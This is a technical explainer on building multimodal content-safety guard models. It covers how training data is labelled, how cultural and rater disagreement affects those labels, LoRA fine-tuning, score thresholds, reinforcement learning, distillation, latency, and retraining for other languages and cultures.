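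For samples that combine a picture and a text, the developers ask about each part separately and then about the two together, and they label the combination unsafe if either part is unsafe. A photograph of heroin with the caption "how do I buy this" is therefore labelled unsafe if the picture alone is. This rule is harder to defend than the pipeline's other choices because it labels a sample safe when the two parts are unsafe only in combination (a cross-modal risk). Some of the source data sets may contain correct labels for such cases, but the rule cannot create any.

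Finally, the developers used other models to filter the data. For text, a language model judged each sample again, and the developers removed those where it disagreed with the original label. For images, a vision-language model scored every pair of picture and question. Violations were rare and safe examples plentiful, so the developers set a looser threshold for violations to avoid losing them. This filtering removes many labelling mistakes, which are common in public data sets. It also removes examples that the human annotator labelled correctly and the model got wrong, which are the ones a guard would have learned the most from.

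### Labels from models that must agree

*SingGuard* describes a corpus of roughly 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 multimodal ones, with many of the labels produced by models. Ant Group mapped existing public labels onto its own taxonomy and sent unlabelled and ambiguous items to several large models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-4.5V. It kept an item only if each model gave the same answer on repeated attempts and the models agreed with each other.

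The accepted items then had to pass two more checks. If an item failed the check on its "safe" or "unsafe" label, the developers discarded it. If it failed only on the category of harm, they kept it as a hard case or as a seed for new synthetic examples. They also checked translated samples again, because translation can weaken a harmful meaning, and dropped those whose intent no longer fitted the label. (Some examples appear several times with different labels, under edited rules, to teach the guard to follow a changing policy.)

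On an internal validation set that people had labelled, this process classified items as safe or unsafe with more than 90% accuracy. That is good for an automatic method, but even at 95% accuracy, 30,000 of the 600,000 multimodal samples would have the wrong label.

Requiring models to agree on a label helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 10% of items and their mistakes are independent, then out of 1,000 items, all three will on average be right about 729 and wrong about one, so almost all the labels they agree on will be correct. If they always fail on the same items, they will agree about everything and 10% of the labels will be wrong.

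The evidence suggests that real models are partway towards the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best single member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and between models that are individually accurate. Neither result comes from safety labelling, so the numbers may not carry over. SingGuard's three named labellers come from different developers, which helps, but all three are strong models, which tend to share errors.

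Shared errors can also favour one country's view. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) asked five large VLMs to judge memes that people in five countries had labelled. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and input, the models' answers matched the American labels best. Several such models could therefore agree on the American view of a meme while most people in India saw it differently.

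These models are now two years old, but Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, found a related problem with a newer one. They wrote prompts for scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are insulting or threatening in one region, and native speakers confirmed the harm. On a scale from 0 to 10, an AI judge scored these scenes 0.82 points lower when it had no cultural instructions than when it was told to judge as an anthropologist of the region. Its scores for plainly harmful prompts were similar either way. Both sets of scores come from an AI, so the gap measures the effect of the instructions, not how far the judge is from people in the region.

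A guard trained on such labels learns the same blind spot, and a test set labelled by the same models will not reveal it. A second weakness of Ant Group's pipeline is that it drops many of the items on which models disagree, which are often the borderline cases. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) describes a better method, in which three models label each meme and people review those on which the models disagree. This still misses mistakes that all three models make, so a developer should also have people label a random sample of the items on which the models agreed.

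### What a yes-or-no label hides

A single "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish extremely harmful content from mildly harmful content or content that could have been labelled either way. SafeAtlas-VL, which has 1.5 million training instances, instead uses five levels: safe core, safe leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe leaning disputed and unsafe core. The instances include pictures alone, pictures with a user's request, and pictures with both a request and a reply.

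For requests and replies, the team set the levels by running three existing guards on every item and comparing their results. Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL classify an item as "safe" or "unsafe", while Qwen3Guard also has a middle category, giving 12 possible combinations. Items that all three guards label "safe" are safe core, and those that all three label "unsafe" are unsafe core. The team sorted the mixed combinations into the levels between, using two data sets with known labels to check that each higher level contained a larger share of unsafe items.

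The scale therefore measures how far the three guards agree, not how bad the content is. A mildly offensive picture that every guard flags goes at the top, and a horrifying war photograph that one guard allows as news goes lower. One of the three, Qwen3Guard, processes only text, so it would label "how do I buy this" without the photograph, which might show shoes or heroin. Some of the disagreement in the labels must come from this missing information rather than from real ambiguity.

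For pictures without text, the team instead had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, label each one, and kept only those on which the models agreed. This discards the disputed pictures, and it relies on two models from the same developer, which are the most likely to share mistakes.

The results of the human checks depend heavily on what people were asked to do. Reviewers who inspected 4,500 instances judged 94.3% of them correct. But when five annotators assigned levels to 600 instances themselves, the original label matched their most common choice only 52.5% of the time, and came within one level of it 83.8% of the time. The second test is more informative, because accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

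People agreed more about which of two items was riskier. When the items were two or more levels apart, human judgement contradicted the order of the labels in only about 6% of cases. The guard trained on the data also came closer to the human levels than its training labels did, with 59.8% exact matches, presumably because training on so many examples averaged out some of the noise. The levels are useful for ranking items, for example to decide what a human reviewer should see first, but a difference of one level means little.

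### Who is doing the rating

With enough raters per picture, a developer can directly measure how much people disagree. For DIVE, 637 raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts that produced them. Google recruited similar numbers of raters from each of 30 groups, which combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each picture received 20 to 30 or more ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Raters answered once for themselves and once for how they thought others would feel.

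Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Rastogi and colleagues chose the pictures partly because trained reviewers had already disagreed about them, so agreement would be higher for ordinary content.

The differences between groups were real but mostly small. When a man and a woman rated the same picture, the probability that the woman's rating was higher was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 between Black and White raters and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, regardless of group. Group membership still mattered for some pictures. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, simulated five-person panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that panels of everyone else passed.

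Trained policy reviewers and two guards, LlavaGuard and a version of ShieldGemma, also missed many of the "bias" pictures that DIVE's raters found harmful. But the reviewers judged whether a picture broke a written policy, while the raters judged how harmful they found it. Wang and colleagues found that raters were also uneasy about distorted faces and pictures that did not match their prompts, flaws that few policies prohibit. When one prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, most raters who gave a reason called the result violent, and several said the paint looked like blood.

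DIVE provides little evidence about differences between countries, because all its raters lived in the United States or Britain. Its "East Asian" group also included people from the Middle East. Multi3Hate provides better evidence. Bui and colleagues translated the captions of 300 memes and had at least five native speakers in each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) decide whether each meme was hate speech.

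On average, the majority verdicts of two countries matched for 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most, at 78%, and the United States and India least, at 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44%. The subject of the meme made a large difference:

| Subject | Average agreement | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78% | US–Germany, 83% | US–India, 74% |
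| Ethnicity | 77% | US–Germany, 81% | US–India, 70% |
| Political issues | 75% | US–Germany, 77% | US–China, 61% |
| Nationality | 69% | US–Germany, 72% | US–India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 61% | US–Germany, 73% | US–China, 42% |

Some of this disagreement would happen without any cultural difference. Random groups drawn from all five countries agreed with each other 79% of the time. Nationality therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points of the average disagreement, and 12 points between the United States and India. The researchers asked seven people with ties to both of those countries why the two differed. Their explanations mostly concerned social norms, sensitivity about minorities, history, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Language errors accounted for about 5%.

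These memes are about contentious subjects, and raters may disagree less over gore or nudity. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety data sets that recorded both the demographics and the countries of their raters. They sorted countries into four groups by their answers to the World Values Survey. In most of the data sets they could analyse this way, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe to exactly one group, so raters from the other groups alone would have marked them safe. For DIVE the share was 13.9%.

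With a stricter threshold for certainty, the overall share falls to about 3%. In DIVE, a rater's cultural background did not help predict ratings once the researchers had accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. It did help, however, in six of the other seven data sets, all but one of which contain text rather than pictures.

Asking many people about every picture is expensive. Google paid each DIVE rater $22.50 for about 50 pictures, or roughly $14 per picture for 32 ratings. At that price, a million pictures would cost about $14 million. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably replace raters from different cultures. Models were somewhat better at finding the items that needed a varied panel, but the best scored an F1 of only 0.72 on a balanced, text-only test, where flagging everything would have scored 0.67.

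A more dependable way to save money is to collect two or three ratings per picture, from people in different groups, and pay for more only where the ratings differ. A developer building a guard for one region needs raters from that region in the first round, since outsiders may all agree that a local insult is harmless. Rewriting existing examples for the local culture costs less than collecting new ones, but local people still have to check the labels. Saakyan and colleagues recommend choosing raters by where they were born or have lived longest rather than where they live now. The developer should also keep every individual rating, because no one can tell from a majority label which group disagreed.

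## Training the model and reading its verdict

Once the labelled examples are ready, the developer can use them to train a VLM as a guard. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 is a convenient example because the company has published the recipe, the weights and much of the data.

### Choosing the base model

Singh and colleagues wanted a base model that they could release openly, that ran on modest hardware, and that handled images and many languages. They considered four families of models available in late 2025. The smallest models in NVIDIA's own Nemotron VL family and Meta's multimodal Llama family were too large, with at least nine billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen VL models came in suitable sizes but did worse across languages in early experiments. So they chose Google's Gemma 3-4B, which has four billion parameters and was trained on text in more than 140 languages.

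Size matters more for a guard than for an assistant because a guard may have to check every message both on the way in and on the way out. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which describes another small guard, lists high running costs and slow responses among the obstacles to moderating content with large general-purpose models. However, a small model stores less knowledge about the world, so it will probably miss obscure symbols and slang more often.

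The choice of base model also determines how much the model still has to learn. Gemma 3-4B scored an F1 of 0.75 on VLGuard, a public test that pairs pictures with requests, before NVIDIA trained it. Training raised this to 0.90. On the text prompts in Aegis 2.0 the gain was smaller, from 0.81 to 0.86. Ministral-3B, the base model for Mistral's Shieldstral, did not flag a single violation in one of Mistral's validation sets until it had some safety training. A developer should always run the untrained base model on the test set first, since only the improvement over that score is due to the training.

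### Fine-tuning with LoRA

NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on inputs paired with correct outputs. The model computes a probability p for each token of the correct output, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The penalty for each token is −log(p). If the correct token is "unsafe", the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. NVIDIA used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

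W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

in place of W. The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls the strength of the correction. For example, a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns holds four million numbers. At rank 8, B has 2,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 2,000 columns, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves a great deal of memory during training. Afterwards, the developer can add the correction to W permanently. NVIDIA did so, and the finished guard therefore has the same size and structure as the original Gemma model.

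Singh and colleagues used a rank of 8 and an α of 32, and trained for five epochs, or complete passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, rose to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training and then gradually declined.

Anyone copying the recipe will find a discrepancy in the rank. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the description published with the weights, reports a rank of 16 and a search that covered only ranks 16 and 32. The search also tried five learning rates, and NVIDIA chose the highest, so an even higher one might have worked better.

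The exact rank may not matter much. *Shieldstral* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found almost no difference in F1. On Aegis 2.0 validation data, LoRA scored 87.1% and full fine-tuning scored 87.8%. On Mistral's own fine-grained categories, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning scored 83.9%. Since adjusting every weight brought no clear benefit, doubling the rank is unlikely to help much.

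A subtler problem arises when the correct output includes an explanation. If an explanation has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes one of the 201 penalties, and the model can reduce its total penalty considerably by learning to write fluent explanations. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which presents an image guard that can explain its verdicts, gives the verdict tokens extra weight. A weight of 20 would make the verdict 9% of the total in this example. Accuracy rose as the weight increased, then fell when the weight became so large that the model neglected the rest of the answer.

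They also changed the vocabulary so that each category name was a single token. Otherwise, the model would need several steps to write a name such as "Weapons_Substance_Abuse". The change cut the time per verdict by 18% and slightly improved accuracy. It is one of the easiest improvements for a developer with a fixed list of categories to make.

### What goes in and what comes out

Nemotron 3.5 accepts a user's prompt and, optionally, one image and an assistant's reply. Software inserts these into a template with instructions and the default list of 24 categories, the operator's own list, or a policy in free text. The operator cannot supply both a list and a policy. Two switches at the end of the template control whether the guard names the categories and whether it writes out its reasoning first.

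The guard resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels. This is ample for a photograph of a knife, but it may make small print in a tall screenshot illegible. The model can accept up to 128,000 tokens, but NVIDIA trained it on examples of at most 8,000, so an operator with a very long policy would be relying on behaviour that NVIDIA did not train.

The output is a few lines of text. In NVIDIA's example, a user sends a photograph and asks how to steal money "from here", and the assistant declines. The expected output labels the user's message unsafe and the reply safe, and gives the category as illegal activity. If the assistant instead describes how to get past the guard and into the vault, the expected output labels both unsafe and adds fraud to the categories. The output has only one list of categories for the whole exchange, so an operator cannot tell from it whether the fraud was in the question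 or the answer.

Written verdicts are easy for people to read, but software has to extract the label from the text, and sometimes the model's output doesn't fit the expected format. Ant Group's developers counted such outputs as errors when they tested SingGuard. Operators also need a rule for handling them, and sending the item to a second check is safer than treating a missing verdict as "safe".

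### A score from "yes" and "no"

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. Shieldstral, which answers a yes-or-no question about each item, never needs to write its answer down. The software takes the logits for "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer would begin and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

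s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose the question is "Does this image promote violence?", the logit for "yes" is 1.0 and the logit for "no" is −0.5. Then exp(1.0) is 2.718 and exp(−0.5) is 0.607, so the score is 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 0.607), or 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 4.0 and 2.5 would give the same score, and equal logits always give 0.5.

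*Shieldstral* flags anything that scores at least 0.5, which is the same as choosing the more probable word. An operator can move this threshold based on measured error rates. An item that scores 0.82 would count as a violation on a children's site with a threshold of 0.3 but not on an adult forum with a threshold of 0.9. The operator can also sort a review queue by score. Neither is possible if the software records only the word "unsafe" without its probability.

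A score of 0.82 means that "yes" received 82% of the probability the model gave to "yes" and "no" combined, not that 82% of such items are violations. Some models also produce more extreme scores than others. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, which describes the multimodal version of a guard that answers with a single "1" or "0", warns customers that the new model is more confident on average than its predecessor and that their old thresholds will not carry over. The formula also ignores every other word in the vocabulary. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9% and "no" 0.2%, and nearly all the rest went to words that make no sense as an answer, the score would still be 0.82. This should be rare after training, but an unusual input could cause it, and you could not tell from the score alone.

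The other drawback is that each score covers only one question, whereas Nemotron 3.5 can list every violated category in a single answer. Written labels are therefore better for sorting violations into many categories, while scores suit products with a few very important rules.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce reference answers. This works well for a one-word verdict but less well for reasoning, because there are many good ways to reason about a picture and the training data contains only one of them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

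*SingGuard* uses both methods in turn. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write its output in a fixed order, starting with "safe" or "unsafe", then checking each rule in the policy, and then giving a final answer that names the violated rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward for the final answer is 0.8 for the correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.2 for the correct category. An answer that flags a harmful item but names the wrong category still gets 0.8, while one that calls the item safe gets nothing.

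Training then adjusts each reward by subtracting the average for all answers about the same item and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Say the model writes four answers about a picture of a weapon. One is fully correct, one says "unsafe" but names the wrong category, and two say "safe". The rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.45, and the adjusted values are about 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. If the other three answers had all been fully correct, the one with the wrong category would have been below average and training would have made it less likely. Training therefore starts to discourage wrong categories once the model reliably gets the verdict right.

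If all four answers earn the same reward, every adjusted value is zero and the model learns nothing from the item. To avoid wasting computation on such items, Zhu and colleagues, who built the guard for text, images, video and audio, first have the fine-tuned model answer each training item several times. They keep only the items it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. As with Mistral's filtering of its training data, some of the discarded items will be correctly labelled, so it would help to have a person check those the model always gets wrong.

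Unusually, SingGuard leaves the first token out of the reinforcement learning update, because after fine-tuning that token could have too much influence on the rest of the output. Once the model had written "safe", its reasoning tended to justify that word instead of checking the rules.

Excluding the first token helps when an answer opens with "safe", works through the rules, finds a violation and correctly ends with "unsafe". This answer earns the full reward, and training would normally credit every token, including the mistaken first word. That would teach the model to open with "safe" on similar items. With the first token excluded, only the reasoning and the final answer get credit, so the model can learn to correct a bad start.

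The second stage, reinforcement learning, brought moderate gains on tests with images. With reasoning switched on, F1 rose from 0.892 after fine-tuning to 0.912 on image tests, and from 0.887 to 0.910 on tests combining images and text. On text replies, it fell slightly, from 0.872 to 0.870. The comparison covers reinforcement learning as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out the first token.

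Direct preference optimisation is a simpler alternative that needs no reward program. The developer collects the model's mistakes, pairs each with a corrected answer, and trains the model to prefer the correction. Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision this way, using errors from their validation set. This turns the validation set into training data, so the developer must measure accuracy on different data.

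### Direct answers and written reasoning

A guard that writes an explanation takes longer because it generates text one token at a time. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, notes that reasoning guards produce hundreds of tokens per decision and suggests pairing them with faster classifiers. It is less clear whether the extra text improves the verdict.

*SafeVision* tests the same model in two modes, returning either a label alone or a label with an explanation. Adding the explanation increased the time per image from 0.065 to 0.313 seconds. Average accuracy was 89.1% in both modes on six test sets of fairly simple pictures, each covering one kind of harm, such as weapons or cigarettes. A moderator handling an appeal might still want the explanation.

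Reasoning seems more likely to help when the rules are complicated. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, which describes a text-only predecessor of Nemotron 3.5, recommends turning reasoning off for the standard categories and on for complex or unfamiliar policies. But Nemotron 3.5 had an average F1 of 0.85 on two tests of custom policies, with or without reasoning.

The reasoning can be more about the output format than about whether the request is safe. In an example NVIDIA published, a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol under a policy that permits general health advice. The model classifies the request in a few sentences, then writes more about whether its output should include a line for the assistant's reply, even though there is no reply. NVIDIA had already used a second model to shorten the reasoning in its training examples.

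Zhu and colleagues used the reward to shorten the model's output. Half of the reward depends on the verdict for the prompt and half on the verdict for the reply. If both are correct, the model loses some of the reward for exceeding a target length, and the penalty grows with the excess up to a fixed maximum. If either verdict is wrong, there is no length penalty, so the model can reason for longer on items it has not yet solved. The average output of their smaller model fell by more than a third, from 278 tokens to 177, while F1 on prompts rose slightly, from 85.3% to 86.2%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced the same F1 on prompts, but the average output was 281 tokens.

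SingGuard can also decide item by item whether to reason. In its hybrid mode, the model produces only the opening verdict, and the software computes a confidence from the probabilities of the two possible words:

confidence = p(chosen verdict) ÷ (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

The confidence is calculated in the same way as Shieldstral's score, but for whichever verdict the model chose. If it reaches a level the operator has set, the process stops there. Otherwise the model checks the rules and gives a final answer. With the logits from the earlier example, "unsafe" would have a confidence of 0.82, so the operator would get an immediate verdict if the level were 0.8, and the reasoning as well if it were 0.9.

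*SingGuard* reports these results for the three modes:

| Mode | What the model writes | F1, images | F1, images with text | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Verdict and category | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | Verdict alone if confident, otherwise reasoning and a final answer | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.67 |
| Slow | Verdict, reasoning and a final answer | 0.912 | 0.910 | 7.28 |

Slow mode takes 17 times as long as fast mode and gains less than one point of F1. Hybrid mode gets most of that gain and averages 0.67 seconds per item, a quarter of a second more than fast mode. If items the model is confident about take as long as in fast mode and the rest take as long as in slow mode, only 3% or 4% of items needed the reasoning. People waiting on those items would wait about seven seconds, much longer than the average.

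Hybrid mode has two weaknesses. Confident verdicts come without a category, so an operator who needs one has to run the item again in fast mode. More seriously, the rule selects items the model is unsure about, and these are not always the ones it gets wrong. A guard that has never encountered a regional insult may confidently pass it, so the reasoning that might have caught it never runs. A developer can check for this by running slow mode on a random sample of the confident verdicts and counting how many change.

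### Shrinking and merging models

SingGuard comes in versions with two, four and eight billion parameters. The smallest initially struggled with newly added rules, exceptions and rare kinds of harm, so the developers used the largest to teach it, a method called distillation. In its simplest form, a small model learns to copy answers written by a large one. Because the small model trains only on the large model's answers, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

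The developers reversed the roles, so the small model writes an answer and, at each token, the large model supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training moves the small model's probabilities towards those. If the small model misreads an exception halfway through an answer, the large model's probabilities show how to continue from that point.

Distillation raised the small model's F1, averaged over four groups of tests, from 0.863 to 0.884. The large model, which has four times as many parameters, scored 0.893, so distillation closed about 70% of the gap. The small model will also have learned some of the large model's mistakes.

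Training Mistral's Shieldstral on generated examples that contrast neighbouring categories raised recall but lowered precision and, slightly, accuracy on Aegis 2.0. Mistral recovered most of these losses by merging models, which means blending their weights without further training.

The final *Shieldstral* gives a weight of 0.6 to the version trained on all the data, 0.3 to the version trained on public data alone, and 0.1 to Mistral's general instruction-following model of the same size. The method blends two models at a time and moves along an arc between their weights instead of a straight line. On validation data, the results were:

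| Version | F1, Aegis 2.0 | F1, fine-grained | Precision, fine-grained | Recall, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5% | 61.1% | 90.8% | 46.0% |
| Public and generated data | 87.1% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 95.0% |
| Merged | 88.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 85.7% |

The merged model has better precision on the fine-grained categories than either of the trained versions and recovers most of the loss on Aegis 2.0. But it misses more violations than the version trained on all the data, with recall of 85.7% compared with 95.0%. For a category such as terrorism, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, that version might be the better choice. Merging is quick to try because it needs no training, but it works only between models with the same structure, and usually only if they share a base model.

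### How long a verdict takes

Singh and colleagues timed Nemotron 3.5 on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, with one request at a time and reasoning switched off. A verdict on an image with text took 76 milliseconds on average, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4, which has three times as many parameters. For text with a custom policy, Nemotron took 33 milliseconds and Llama Guard took 44.

Most of that time goes to processing the input. Nemotron 3.5 produced its first token after 60 milliseconds for images with text and after 17 for text alone, and in both cases it needed another 16 to finish. Shortening the verdict therefore cannot save much time on images. These figures are for an otherwise idle machine. When many requests arrive together, the chip processes more per second but each one takes longer, so an operator should measure delay at the busiest hour.

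In a chat product, 76 milliseconds is too short for most users to notice, and even a few seconds may be tolerable if the guard runs before anything appears on screen. Live video allows much less delay. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video generators, prepared for models that show a video as they generate it. For its ordinary videos, Runway checks the user's request, generates the whole video, and checks the result before anyone sees it. With a live stream, the viewer is already watching when that last check would begin.

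Runway's new system still checks the request first. As the video plays, it sends frames to a guard model and stops the stream if the guard finds a violation. The system then checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, because frames that look harmless individually can break the rules together.

The check on the stream takes less than half a second on average. At 24 frames a second, a viewer could see up to about 12 frames of prohibited material in that time. A guard that took as long as SingGuard's slow mode would let through about 175 frames. In Runway's tests, the check on the request blocked most of the worst content, but some borderline requests got through and produced glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. Half a second of exposure is probably acceptable for mild violations, but it is unacceptable for the most severe ones, so the check on the request has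 to catch those.

This system uses CoPE-B, a guard model from the company Zentropi. It is a LoRA fine-tune of a Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and the model uses eight of them at a time. Zentropi says CoPE-B is about as fast as an ordinary model with four billion parameters when it handles one request at a time. But all 25.2 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, and Zentropi recommends a chip with 141 gigabytes, so the design would not suit the modest hardware that NVIDIA had in mind.

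CoPE-B's accuracy on images is less well established than its speed. Zentropi's published scores for the multimodal version, including an average F1 of 0.82, all come from tests on text, and the company says no standard test yet exists for image guards that follow a supplied policy. An operator who wants to use CoPE-B on video frames would first have to label some frames and measure its error rate on them.

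## Retraining for a language and a culture

A guard trained on English examples can fail abroad because of language, locale or culture, and each needs a different remedy. Language is the problem when the guard understands Thai or Arabic less well than English. Locale means the way people in one place use a language that others share. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the example of the Mandarin word 媳婦 (*xífù*), which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. Culture is the problem when people understand every word but disagree about whether the content is harmful. Chu and colleagues expect a prompt about same-sex marriage to need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore.

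A claim that a guard "supports Mandarin" covers only the first of these. There is much more evidence on all three for text guards than for image guards.

### How much language and culture each cost

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is a test that separates the effect of language from the effect of culture. It covers seven Southeast Asian countries, and every prompt has an English version and a local-language version. The general prompts come from English safety tests, and native speakers corrected the translations. Native speakers also wrote the local-topic prompts, which are clearly safe or clearly harmful requests about subjects such as festivals, landmarks and public figures. The taboo prompts ask for content that encourages something people in a particular country should not do, or presents it as acceptable.

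The researchers scored guards, general-purpose models and commercial filters by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision and recall across all possible thresholds as one number, here out of 100. Switching from English to a local language lowered scores by between five and six points on average for each kind of prompt. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages. Local topics did little to lower scores, and in English most systems scored higher on them than on the general prompts. But scores on the taboo prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general ones, even in English.

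The 36-point drop probably overstates the effect of culture. A guard that guessed at random would have an AUPRC close to the percentage of items that are harmful, so a test with fewer harmful items produces lower scores. Annotators often disagreed about the taboo prompts, such as whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. The researchers counted disputed prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones. For replies, they counted disputed items as harmful, and the drop was 21 points, still more than three times the drop from changing the language.

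Instructing a guard to consider a country's cultural norms apparently helps only if the model has already learned those norms in training. Tasawong and colleagues tested such an instruction on taboo prompts in local languages. It raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.7. A policy that spelled out the norms might work better, but the developer would have to know them.

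### Translating and rewriting English examples

The cheapest way to get training data in other languages is to convert English data. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA converted the English examples from Aegis 2.0 without asking people to write or label anything new.

A language model first sorts the examples into those tied to a particular region or group and those that mean the same anywhere. For example, a request for another joke about Jews counts as culture-bound because it may have little relevance in India, while a question about how to rob a house counts as generic. The developers compared this sorting with GPT-4o's, and the two matched on 95% of examples.

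Another model, Mixtral-8x22B, then adapts the culture-bound examples to the target culture by changing names, places, idioms, festivals, food and clothing while keeping the original message. For India, the request for a joke about Jews becomes a request for a joke about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men. The model writes these versions in English because the developers found that open models handle other languages less well. Four models then vote on whether each new version is safe, and the developers keep it only if the majority vote matches the original's label.

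Google's translation service then converts the rewritten and the generic examples into eight languages. The developers preferred it to a language model partly because it does not refuse to translate harmful text.

The last step is to filter the translations. Software translates each example back into English, and an English guard labels both the original and the back-translation. If the labels differ, the developers discard the example. This would remove a threat that came back as a polite request, but also a good translation if the error arose only in the back-translation. Separately, a language model rates the quality of each translation, and the developers remove the worst.

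The finished data set has 386,661 examples in nine languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. NVIDIA used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, with LoRA. To find out which steps helped, Joshi and colleagues trained several versions and averaged their F1 over six multilingual test sets:

| Training data | Average F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
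| English only | 64.2% | |
| Translated | 81.7% | 17.5 |
| Culturally rewritten and translated | 82.8% | 1.1 |
| Generated jailbreak prompts added | 83.1% | 0.3 |
| Further quality filtering (the full recipe) | 84.2% | 1.1 |

Translation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On prompts from the developers' own test set, F1 rose from 50.0% to 85.2% in Japanese but barely changed in English.

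The one-point gain from cultural rewriting probably has little to do with culture. More than 80% of it comes from two tests, XSafety and the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, both of which Tasawong and colleagues describe as mostly translations of English data. On PolyGuardPrompts, rewriting also raised the score for *English* prompts, from 81.1% to 84.8%. On RTP-LX, a test for which people translated and annotated toxic prompts with local culture in mind, rewriting lowered F1 slightly, from 90.4% to 89.9%. It is more likely that rewriting helped by making the training examples more varied.

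Joshi and colleagues also report separate results for the culture-bound part of their test set, where rewriting should matter most. F1 on prompts rose from 93.0% to 94.8%, with the largest gain in Thai. Rewriting helped, but the version trained on plain translations already performed nearly as well.

### A high score on culturally adapted prompts

Nemotron 3.5, the newer NVIDIA guard, seems to show a much larger benefit. Singh and colleagues tested it on Aegis examples in several languages, separating culturally adapted examples from generic ones. The table gives F1 scores and includes the base model, Gemma 3-4B.

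| Model | Adapted prompts | Generic prompts | Adapted replies | Generic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Nemotron 3.5 scores 11 points higher than Qwen3Guard, a multilingual guard from Alibaba, on adapted prompts and three points lower on generic ones. But NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 on the output of the CultureGuard pipeline, which also produced the adapted test. Unlike Qwen3Guard, Nemotron 3.5 was therefore trained on many examples with the same style of rewriting and the same kind of labels as the test.

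PolyGuard's score has a similar problem, because PolyGuard was one of the four models that voted on which rewritten examples stayed in the test. The vote also made the test easier by removing examples with disputed labels. In Joshi and colleagues' results, the guard trained on rewritten data scored 89% on the English part of the culture-bound test and between 95% and 97% in every other language. A guard from an American company is unlikely to understand Thai culture better than American culture, so the rewritten examples must be simpler.

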